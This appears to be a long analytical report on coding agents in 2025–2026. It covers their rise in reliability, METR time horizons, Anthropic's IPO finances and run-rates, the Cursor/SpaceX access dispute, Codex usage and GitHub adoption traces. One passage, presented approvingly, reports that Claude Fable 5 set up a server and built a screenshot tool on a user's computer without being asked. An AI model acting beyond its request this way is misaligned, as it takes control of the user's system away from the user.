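For most of 2025, agents still made frequent mistakes. Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Claude Code needed too many corrections in its first nine months to become part of his daily work. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the agent got most of his everyday problems right. New OpenAI models had a similar effect on Codex that month. One of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out on 19 November, and Willison noted at the time that OpenAI had trained it for long tasks that need repeated compaction.

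Other programmers described the same change. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The writer Paul Ford had found earlier tools useful but clumsy, and now watched an agent run for an hour and produce whole websites, which were flawed but credible. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) emphasizes the combination of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code's harness. *45 Thoughts About Agents* reports that its author, who had stopped programming in 2023, could build software with Claude Code without looking at the code, which he thought had not been possible before Opus 4.5.

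Willison collected several of these statements under a tag for the "November 2025 inflection", so his collection leaves out people who noticed no change. Usage figures provide some evidence that does not depend on impressions. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's weekly active users doubled between 1 January and 12 February 2026. This jump came a few weeks after the new models because, as Willison recalls, he and many others spent the December holidays trying out the new agents and were ready to use them for work in January.

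Benchmark scores gave little warning of the change. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench problems, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% by OpenAI's own measurement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model from two months earlier, had scored 77.2%. (Neither figure is comparable with Devin's, which came from the original set.)

The break-even calculation helps explain how a modest improvement in an agent's success rate can change whether people use it. For the 90-minute task, with three hours lost on each failure, an agent that succeeds 65% of the time adds about 20 minutes to the programmer's work on average. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves her about 20 minutes, so she would use it every day but would not use the first.

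### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures improvement on a continuous scale. It estimates how long skilled people need for a range of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 60-minute horizon therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes for each attempt.

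In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the two models nine months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 113 days. METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's estimate fell by the full 20%, its horizon would be 256 minutes and the doubling time about 130 days.

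A simplified version of the curve connects these figures to the programmer's decision. Let the chance of success on a task of t minutes, for a model with a horizon of h minutes, be

P = h / (h + t)

This gives a success rate of 50% when the task is as long as the horizon, and 80% when it is a quarter as long. On the 90-minute feature, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 40% of the time and Opus 4.5 78%, or 74% after the largest possible correction. A programmer who loses three hours to each failure needs a success rate of 72% before delegating saves her time on average. The exact numbers depend on the shape of the curve and on the guess that she spends 15 minutes describing the task and checking the result, but they illustrate how steady progress on METR's scale can feel sudden to a user.

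One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts eight doublings on METR's scale after the release of GPT-4, from about four minutes to 17 hours in April 2026. METR then announced that it could no longer measure the newest models accurately with its current methods.

How well the measure describes ordinary work is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, and that the messier tasks inside companies give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his argument. On research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. By comparison, the simplified curve with a horizon of 17 hours would give 85% for a three-hour task. The rate also depended heavily on the kind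 of work. In a breakdown by task, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs involving monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI estimated both the human times and the outcomes, and research at an AI company is probably harder to specify than most programming. Even so, the gap is large. METR's figures are good evidence that agents improved quickly, but they are not a reliable guide to how long a job a customer can safely hand over. The success rates in the 90-minute example are probably too high for the same reason.

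### Longer tasks in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released a Mac desktop app for Codex, which let people manage several agents without using a terminal. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than a million people had downloaded it by early March. OpenAI linked the growth in Codex's use that month to a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex. But Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI also launched the app and opened Codex to people on free and low-cost plans at about the same time, so the growth does not measure the effect of the better model alone.

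In July, OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT app, so people could ask questions and delegate coding tasks in the same place. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were also adapting their coding agents for office work, as Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work.

Cognition expanded Devin from the cloud to the user's machine. Product Hunt's *Devin by Cognition* dates Devin for Terminal to late April 2026 and Devin Desktop, which manages local and cloud agents together, to 3 June. Codex had started in the terminal and spread to the cloud, so the two products ended up offering much the same choice between local and cloud agents.

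Users also began to specify less. Willison dates his second inflection point to June and July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. He found that with models of this class he only had to define a goal and supply the necessary tools. When he asked Fable to help with a display fault in the Safari browser, it built its own way to take screenshots and set up a small server on his computer to collect diagnostic messages, though he hadn't asked it to do either.

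Willison's third point, in September and October, concerns 3D graphics and games. He told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it had made for him was not fun enough, and the agent spent 12 hours testing new features and rebalancing the play. No test suite can confirm that a game is fun, so this task lacked the kind of mechanical check that helped the agent fix the rounding bug. Willison found the revised game deeply entertaining, but he is one enthusiast judging his own project, and a programmer who wants to sell a game would need other players to agree.

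Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has produced more systematic evidence on long tasks. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports Epoch's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours, built a software package that would take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. The run cost $251 in tokens. The saving would be large even at the low end of that estimate, but its size is uncertain, and one package is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

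### Cursor's sale and access to models

As people handed over more of their work, they came to depend more on access to particular models. Willison recounts that in June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government placed it under export controls and users lost access to it. They regained access on 1 July.

A commercial dispute then threatened Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. Unlike Claude Code and Codex, Cursor depended partly on models from other companies, including OpenAI, whose Codex competed with it. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which by then also owned his AI business xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November.

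OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and Clubic adds that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since it sold a rival agent and Musk had sued it for $150 billion and lost.

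OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. SpaceX retired the Cursor name on 30 November and renamed the product Grok Build, with a new interface designed for agents. Two days later SpaceX and OpenAI announced a new agreement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), Grok Build will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 family, including its more capable Astra and Sol 6.2 models, with stricter limits on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The news site TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, guessed that OpenAI did not want to lose the revenue from such a popular programming product before going public. OpenAI has not explained its change of mind, and neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

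## How much money do coding agents earn, and how solid are the figures?

The best evidence on what coding agents earn comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. In the nine months to September it took in $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Claude Code earned a substantial part of that, but press reports on the filings give no separate figure for it.

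The available figures fall into three grades of reliability. Accounts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are the most reliable, because auditors check the annual ones and investors can sue over false statements. Companies also publish figures themselves, such as a run-rate in a funding announcement; they know their own numbers but choose which to publish and when. Research firms and journalists publish outside estimates, often based on anonymous sources or their own modelling.

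### Anthropic's accounts

A company must file a prospectus called an S-1 before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October, and the company added its third-quarter results a week later. The figures in the table come from Financial Express, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* and, for the third quarter, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

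| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Computing costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | not given |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | about 160% |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.14 billion | 201% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | just under 60% |

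The operating loss is how much the costs of running the business exceed revenue. The largest cost is computing, both to train new models and to run them for customers. The percentage for 2025 is based on a computing bill of $7.3 billion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the Wall Street Journal on his blog, thezvi. Anthropic made a loss over the half-year in 2026, but its results improved during that period, and it made an operating profit of $974 million between April and June before returning to a loss.

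Headlines about the filing often gave a much larger figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules required the company to record that increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

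Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which reflects what investors expect it to earn.

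### How run-rates relate to revenue

Before October 2026, Anthropic mostly published run-rates, which estimate annual revenue from recent sales. Willison quotes the formula, which Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews obtained from an unnamed person familiar with it. The formula adds 13 times the last 28 days of metered sales to 12 times one month of subscription revenue.

At the end of 2025 the run-rate was about $9 billion, yet Anthropic booked only $4.59 billion for the year. The two figures are compatible because the company was much smaller in January than in December. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the run-rate at $1 billion in December 2024. If it had then grown by the same percentage every month until it reached $9 billion, revenue for the year would have been

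(9 − 1) / ln(9 / 1) ≈ $3.6 billion

If the run-rate had grown by the same number of dollars every month, revenue would have been halfway between $1 billion and $9 billion, or $5 billion. The booked figure falls between these two, as one would expect from the run-rates Anthropic gave during the year. Those were over $5 billion in August and nearly $7 billion in October, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), a Reuters report.

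Multiplying the revenue in each quarterly account by four allows a closer check of the run-rates. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* reports that revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, so revenue in the last quarter of 2025 must have been about $2 billion.

| Quarter | Revenue booked | Times four | Run-rates given at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
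| October to December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | nearly $7 billion (October), about $9 billion (year-end) |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion (12 February), $19 billion (early March), over $30 billion (6 April) |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | over $30 billion (6 April), over $47 billion (May) |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | over $65 billion (by early September), $71 billion (30 September) |

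The booked revenue fits the run-rates in every quarter. Willison predicted this in May, arguing that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud and that an S-1 would soon expose it. The match is also a reason to partly trust Anthropic's statements about Claude Code, which cannot be confirmed from the published accounts.

A run-rate can still mislead when customers pay by use, because the calculation multiplies an unusual month by thirteen. Willison relays an anonymous story from Axios about a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month after it failed to limit its employees' use of Claude. If the story is true and that month fell within the 28 days, the mistake added at least $6 billion to the run-rate, about an eighth of the total for May.

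### How much of this comes from Claude Code?

In July 2025, Anthropic put Claude Code's revenue run-rate at over $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). In early December it announced that the figure had passed $1 billion, as vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* reports. In February 2026 it gave a figure of over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. Later figures are outside estimates, and they conflict with one another.

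| Date | Claude Code's run-rate | Where the figure comes from | Anthropic's total run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | nearly $1 billion | an unnamed source, through Reuters | nearly $7 billion |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | Anthropic | $14 billion |
| End of April 2026 | over $10 billion | figures relayed by the Chinese press | between $30 billion and $47 billion |
| May 2026 | about $8 billion | Sacra | over $47 billion |
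| July and August 2026 | about $14 to 15 billion | figures relayed by the Chinese press | about $65 billion |

Sacra, a research firm that publishes estimates for private companies, puts Claude Code's run-rate in May at least $2 billion below the Chinese press's figure for April. Both figures can be right only if the run-rate fell by that much in a few weeks while Anthropic as a whole was growing very fast. An average of the two would have no clear meaning, because the estimates may count different things. An Anthropic subscription covers both the chatbot and Claude Code, so anyone estimating Claude Code's revenue has to decide how much of the subscription to assign to it.

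Whether Claude Code grew faster than the rest of Anthropic depends on which estimate is used. In February, it made up about 18% of the company's run-rate revenue. With Sacra's figure, its share in May was about 17%, so it had only kept pace. With the higher figures, its share rose to between 22% and 23% by the summer, so it had grown faster.

All of these numbers leave out some of what Anthropic earns from programming. When a Cursor user chooses a Claude model, Cursor pays Anthropic, and the payment counts towards Anthropic's revenue but not Claude Code's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, without separating the two. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst.

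### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

In early September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $65 billion and OpenAI's over $40 billion. The gap looks slightly larger than it is because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. In an example from Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud platform. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the platform's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only the part it keeps for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft.

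The accounting depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions about this, so neither method is necessarily wrong.

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports from the S-1 that Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through cloud marketplaces in 2025 and paid about $351 million in fees on those sales. Subtracting the fees would lower its revenue for the year by 7.6%. A source had told Axios to expect a reduction of 6 to 10%. A 7.6% reduction to $65 billion would be about $5 billion, which would leave Anthropic some $20 billion ahead. Its operating profit or loss would not change, because the fees already count as an expense.

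The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports, citing a source via Reuters, that by October OpenAI was telling investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. That total covers everything OpenAI sells, including ChatGPT subscriptions, so it is too high to be a useful upper limit on Codex's revenue. OpenAI has also sold Codex as part of its ChatGPT plans, so it is even harder to work out how much subscription revenue to attribute to Codex than to Claude Code.

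### Cursor, Devin, Copilot and OpenCode

The Decoder reports that Cursor's annualised revenue rose tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a technology forum post that promotes data from a vendor called CostHawk, gives a later figure of more than $3 billion a year, without evidence. If that figure is roughly right, SpaceX paid about 20 times Cursor's annual revenue.

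Some revenue is counted twice, once by Cursor and again by Anthropic. If a programmer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor passes $60 of it to Anthropic, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, although the programmer spent only $100. Adding up all the companies' revenues therefore exaggerates the size of the market.

Cognition announced in September 2025 that Devin's revenue run-rate had grown from $1 million to $73 million in the nine months to June, before the company bought Windsurf. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2024 that GitHub Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Copilot did not yet have an agent mode, so his comparison covers income from code completion and chat.

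OpenCode is an open-source harness that anyone can use without paying its developers. Users mostly connect it to a model they already pay for, so their money goes to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenCode's own revenue would therefore be a poor measure of how much work people do with it.

### From seats to metered use

Early coding products charged a fixed monthly price per user. This suited code completion, because a programmer can only accept suggestions as fast as she can read them. An agent keeps consuming tokens while she does something else, and she can run several at once.

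The 20-turn session described earlier sent 420,000 tokens to the model. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the input alone would cost $4.20 at full price. Discounts for text that the servers have already processed reduce this considerably. At full price, someone who runs one such session on each of 20 working days uses $84 worth of input a month, and someone who runs 20 sessions a day uses $1,680 worth. If both pay $100 a month for a seat, the seller needs about a hundred light users to make up for each heavy one.

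Sellers can respond by limiting use or by charging for it. In July 2025, vc.ru reported that programmers were leaving Cursor after it quietly introduced limits on its Pro plan. One complained of using up a subscription in three days. Cursor apologised and promised refunds.

In 2025, Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from metered use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters, a split of roughly 83% to 17%. In its S-1, the company calls the metered approach "pay-for-intelligence" and says it expects metered use to remain the substantial majority of revenue. Neither figure isolates coding revenue, because customers can pay for Claude Code either way.

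Metered pricing makes revenue a better measure of how much work people give to agents, but revenue is still a poor measure of how much work agents complete. An agent that tries the same wrong fix ten times earns its maker more than one that succeeds on the first try. The customer pays for those failed attempts, whereas the seller would bear their cost under a fixed price per user.

Customers have started to object to their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes corporate resistance as a particular danger for Anthropic, which depends on businesses more than its rivals do. In May 2026, Anthropic was offering discounts of 10 to 30% on extra credits for Claude. OpenAI also lowered the prices of its cheaper models and said that use had risen as a result. A seller needs 25% more use to earn the same revenue after a 20% price cut, and 43% more after a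 30% cut.

### A few customers account for much of the spending

In the nine months to September 2026, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, and none supplied more than 10%. Anthropic has not named them, so it isn't publicly known whether they include companies that resell Claude inside their own coding products. If they do, part of the concentration would come from many programmers buying through one intermediary.

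Below the top five, about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had spent at least $1 million. More than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. The customer base is therefore broadening, but spending is still very uneven. CostHawk also claims in a post that heavy users dominate spending on coding agents, but its data come from its own customers, who may differ from other programmers.

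Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent the year before, even after subtracting those who left. This figure reflects past spending, and a business that pays by use can spend less without cancelling anything. According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract.

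Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That would be about $1.7 to 2.3 billion for the first nine months. These customers probably include AI developers who use Claude's output to train competing models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to stop distillation, so this revenue should shrink if it succeeds.

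### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Ed Zitron, a writer who has long argued that AI companies cannot make money, made the best-known case against Anthropic's figures. His *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* cites a sworn court statement from March 2026 in which the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put revenue at "exceeding $5 billion to date". The run-rates Anthropic gave between January 2025 and early March 2026 implied about $6.7 billion for those months alone, and Zitron concluded that the numbers were impossible to reconcile. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* compared Rao's figure to an odometer and the run-rates to a speedometer that reads too high.

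The S-1 settles this dispute in Anthropic's favour. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, a total of $5.02 billion. A person familiar with the matter had already told Reuters that Rao's figure covered 2023 to December 2025, according to a passage quoted by two forum users. The run-rates were accurate, but "to date" was a misleading way to describe a total that stopped two months before the statement, and Zitron had reason to be suspicious.

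Zitron did better on costs. In October 2025 he reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud services in nine months, against an estimated $2.55 billion of revenue (OSnews, *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*). The later accounts imply revenue of almost exactly $2.55 billion for those months and total computing costs of about $4.4 billion, so the gap between computing costs and revenue was even wider than his Amazon figures showed.

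The accounts show that computing costs fell from about 172% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to about 57% in the same months of 2026. This contradicts his further argument that costs rise in line with revenue and always will.

Zitron's explanation for Anthropic's second-quarter profit is harder to dismiss. He argued that the profit came from a discount on computing capacity. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June. At the full price, those two months would have cost $2.5 billion, so a reduction of more than 39% would have exceeded the entire profit of $974 million. But his evidence doesn't include the size of the reduction or how much capacity SpaceX delivered in those months, and a lower fee for less capacity would not be a discount.

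Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter, as Zitron expected. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most, citing its second-quarter profit and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion at the end of June, so it had used up only $9.4 billion.

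For the prediction that buyers will prefer agents, the more important question is whether makers sell them for less than they cost to run. Anthropic's accounts give a rough answer for its customers as a whole. Its entire computing bill, which covers training as well as running models for customers, was less than 60% of revenue in 2026. Even with cloud fees of about 8%, the average customer paid more than it cost to serve her. Anthropic may still lose money on heavy subscribers, and Claude Code could do worse than its other products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic notes in the filing that its agent products need more computing power. But the subsidy that sceptics described in 2025 can no longer explain most of the revenue.

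### Whether the revenue will last

Lasn, a developer who uses Claude Code every day, argues in *Anthropic Has No Moat* that customers have little reason to stay once a rival is as good and cheaper. He thinks a programmer can switch models in an afternoon, because her software and instructions stay on her own computer. He puts rival models about two points behind Claude on a coding benchmark, and the best freely downloadable ones about four months behind.

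Anthropic's third quarter gives his argument some support. Revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its run-rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion. If his explanation is right, customers respond to differences in quality within months, and a company can regain lost customers just as quickly.

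Customers also seem to be growing more attached to Anthropic. More than half of those who spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A company that has built its procedures around Claude Code would need time to change them, but switching would still be easier than replacing a database, because competing harnesses support many of the same project files and add-ons.

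Any loss of customers is more dangerous for Anthropic because of when its bills are due. It has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Those payments would take up 87% of revenue at the October run-rate. Anthropic would need about $124 billion of revenue in those twelve months to bring the share down to the recent 57%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a payment and the corresponding expense can fall in different years.

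Investors have assumed far more growth than that. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, econjared calculates that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $519 billion within five years to justify a $2 trillion valuation. At the actual sale valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same method gives about $390 billion, or growth of 37% a year from the October run-rate. Anthropic grew by more than that in the third quarter alone, and its October run-rate was three times the best case it had projected for 2026 a year earlier. But sustaining such growth for five years is much harder at this size, and Anthropic could reach only half of the $390 billion and still more than double its current revenue.

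## Who uses coding agents, and what work do they hand over?

Most figures on how many people use coding agents, and what they use them for, come from the companies that sell the agents. The main independent evidence comes from public code, because agents often leave traces in the projects they work on.

### Traces in public code

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of more than 50 coding agents. These signs include files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and commits (saved sets of changes) that list an agent as author or co-author. Pull requests can also reveal an agent, because some agents have their own GitHub accounts or start their branch names with a standard prefix.

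On 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the projects contained agent files, and 11.51% of the remaining projects had commits linked to an agent. Together, these two groups make up 22.20% of the sample. The upper estimate, 28.66%, allows for projects where people used an agent but turned off its signature.

That figure is high for products that were mostly about a year old. Younger projects had adopted agents more often, but otherwise large and mature projects had adopted them about as often as small ones. The researchers read a sample of the agent-assisted commits, which mostly added features or fixed bugs.

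However, a project counts as an adopter after a single agent file or commit, so the 22% does not measure how many programmers use agents or how much code agents write. It also covers only public projects, and companies keep most of their code private.

### Projects started after August 2025

In a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to projects created after 29 August 2025. They collected the data in early April 2026, when the oldest of these projects were about seven months old. They also reran the search on the original sample.

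| | Original sample | Newer projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects examined | 127,670 | 12,794 |
| Agent files, or an ignore list that names them | 14.70% | 60.03% |
| Any trace (lower estimate) | 26.46% | 71.83% |
| Upper estimate | 32.89% | 76.15% |
| Projects with agent files in which agents signed more than a fifth of commits | 20.13% | 41.94% |

An ignore list tells version-control software which files to leave out of the shared project. If the list names an agent's files, someone on the project probably uses that agent, even though the files never reach GitHub.

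The upper estimate comes from a short calculation. Of the 7,680 newer projects with agent files or a matching ignore list, 73.23% also had commits linked to an agent. Another 1,510 projects had such commits but no files. If commits reveal only 73.23% of the agent users in that second group too, its true size is

1,510 / 0.7323 ≈ 2,062

Adding this to 7,680 gives 9,742 projects, or 76.15% of the sample.

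The researchers' selection criteria probably exaggerate adoption among newer projects. Each project needed at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. Older projects could take years to reach 100 commits, but newer ones had at most seven months, and reaching 100 that quickly is much easier with an agent. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but do not estimate its size. If projects with agents were twice as likely as those without to meet the criteria, a sample with 71.83% adoption would come from a population with about 56%.

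The same bias affects the trend by age. Agent files or matching ignore lists appeared in about 72% of the youngest projects and 44% of those about half a year old. Some of this difference must reflect growing adoption, but a project that reaches 100 commits within a few weeks is also unusually likely to use an agent.

The newer projects also cover unusual subjects. Many are tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools are likely to use agents themselves. A few individuals were very active, including one developer who created more projects with agent traces during the study period than Microsoft did.

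### What the traces miss

Agents can also work without leaving a trace. Claude Code has a setting that removes its signature from commits, and Codex users can change its branch prefix. OpenCode and a smaller agent called Pi may not sign their commits. Code completion leaves no explicit trace, so this method cannot show whether a project without agents uses AI in other ways.

Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents wrote many of the commits that appear to be human. In the original sample, the median commit that listed only human authors added 10 lines. In the newer projects it added 29, almost as many as a signed agent commit in the original sample. The researchers find it implausible that people suddenly began to write so much more per commit.

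Their explanation is plausible, but commit sizes alone do not establish it. Commits to a new project may be larger because programmers are still adding whole files. The researchers call for further study and do not estimate how much agent work they missed.

Hidden use also makes products harder to compare, because a product whose users often switch off its signature would rank too low. Claude Code left traces in 6,443 of the newer projects, about three times as many as Copilot, and Codex was probably second.

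### How many people use Codex?

OpenAI has published a series of weekly user counts for Codex, but the later ones also include another product.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | under 1 million | Codex |
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
| April | 4 million | Codex |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | over 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
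| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | 20 million | probably both |
| End of September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The March figure comes from Kahn, and the June figure from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In June, about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers other than developers. A little over 5% used it for personal purposes, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). That leaves about three quarters, or roughly 3.75 million people, who used Codex mainly to develop software.

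On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) still gave a separate count of over 5 million for Codex that day, but OpenAI then reported the two products together. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the July total covers both and counts weekly users, some of whom may not pay. The August figure falls between two combined counts, so it almost certainly includes ChatGPT Work too.

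In the same week that Codex moved into the ChatGPT app, OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.6, and reset everyone's usage limits to encourage people to try it, 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The combined user count passed 8 million within days, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the new users wrote software.

By the end of September, the combined count had passed 35 million, while ChatGPT as a whole had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The two agent products together therefore had about 3% as many users as ChatGPT. Someone who asks one question also adds as much to a weekly count as someone who runs agents all day.

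### OpenAI's study of Codex

Johnston and colleagues used OpenAI's internal records to look beyond these headcounts. Most of their data ends on 11 June 2026. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them, the business-school researchers David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, were paid contractors on the study. Outsiders cannot check the records, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its agent is popular, but several of the results are less flattering than the company's announcements.

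The study compares individual users, organisational users and OpenAI's own workers. Individual users have personal accounts, free or paid. Organisational users have accounts through a business or other institution.

| | Individual | Organisational | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex within 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
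| Codex users who used a skill within a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once within a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The first two rows cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex, and output tokens are the tokens that the models write. Fewer than one individual user in a hundred had tried Codex during the period, yet Codex produced about a sixth of that group's output. Suppose that a share u of users have tried Codex and that it produces a share t of all output. The average Codex user's output on Codex, relative to the average active user's output on ChatGPT, is then

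(t / u) / (1 − t)

This gives at least 20 for individual users and about 10 for organisational users. The gap in useful work is probably smaller, because agents use many tokens on searches, commands and failed attempts.

Codex use has spread unevenly even within a single profession. Among engineers with organisational accounts, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their output on Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the group's combined output. This could happen if, for example, seven out of ten engineers used only ChatGPT and produced 1,000 tokens each, while the other three produced 100,000 each, 90% of that on Codex. The average of the ten individual shares would be 27%, while Codex's share of the total would be 88%. Most engineers in organisations may therefore have used Codex very little or not at all, even though it accounted for most of the group's output.

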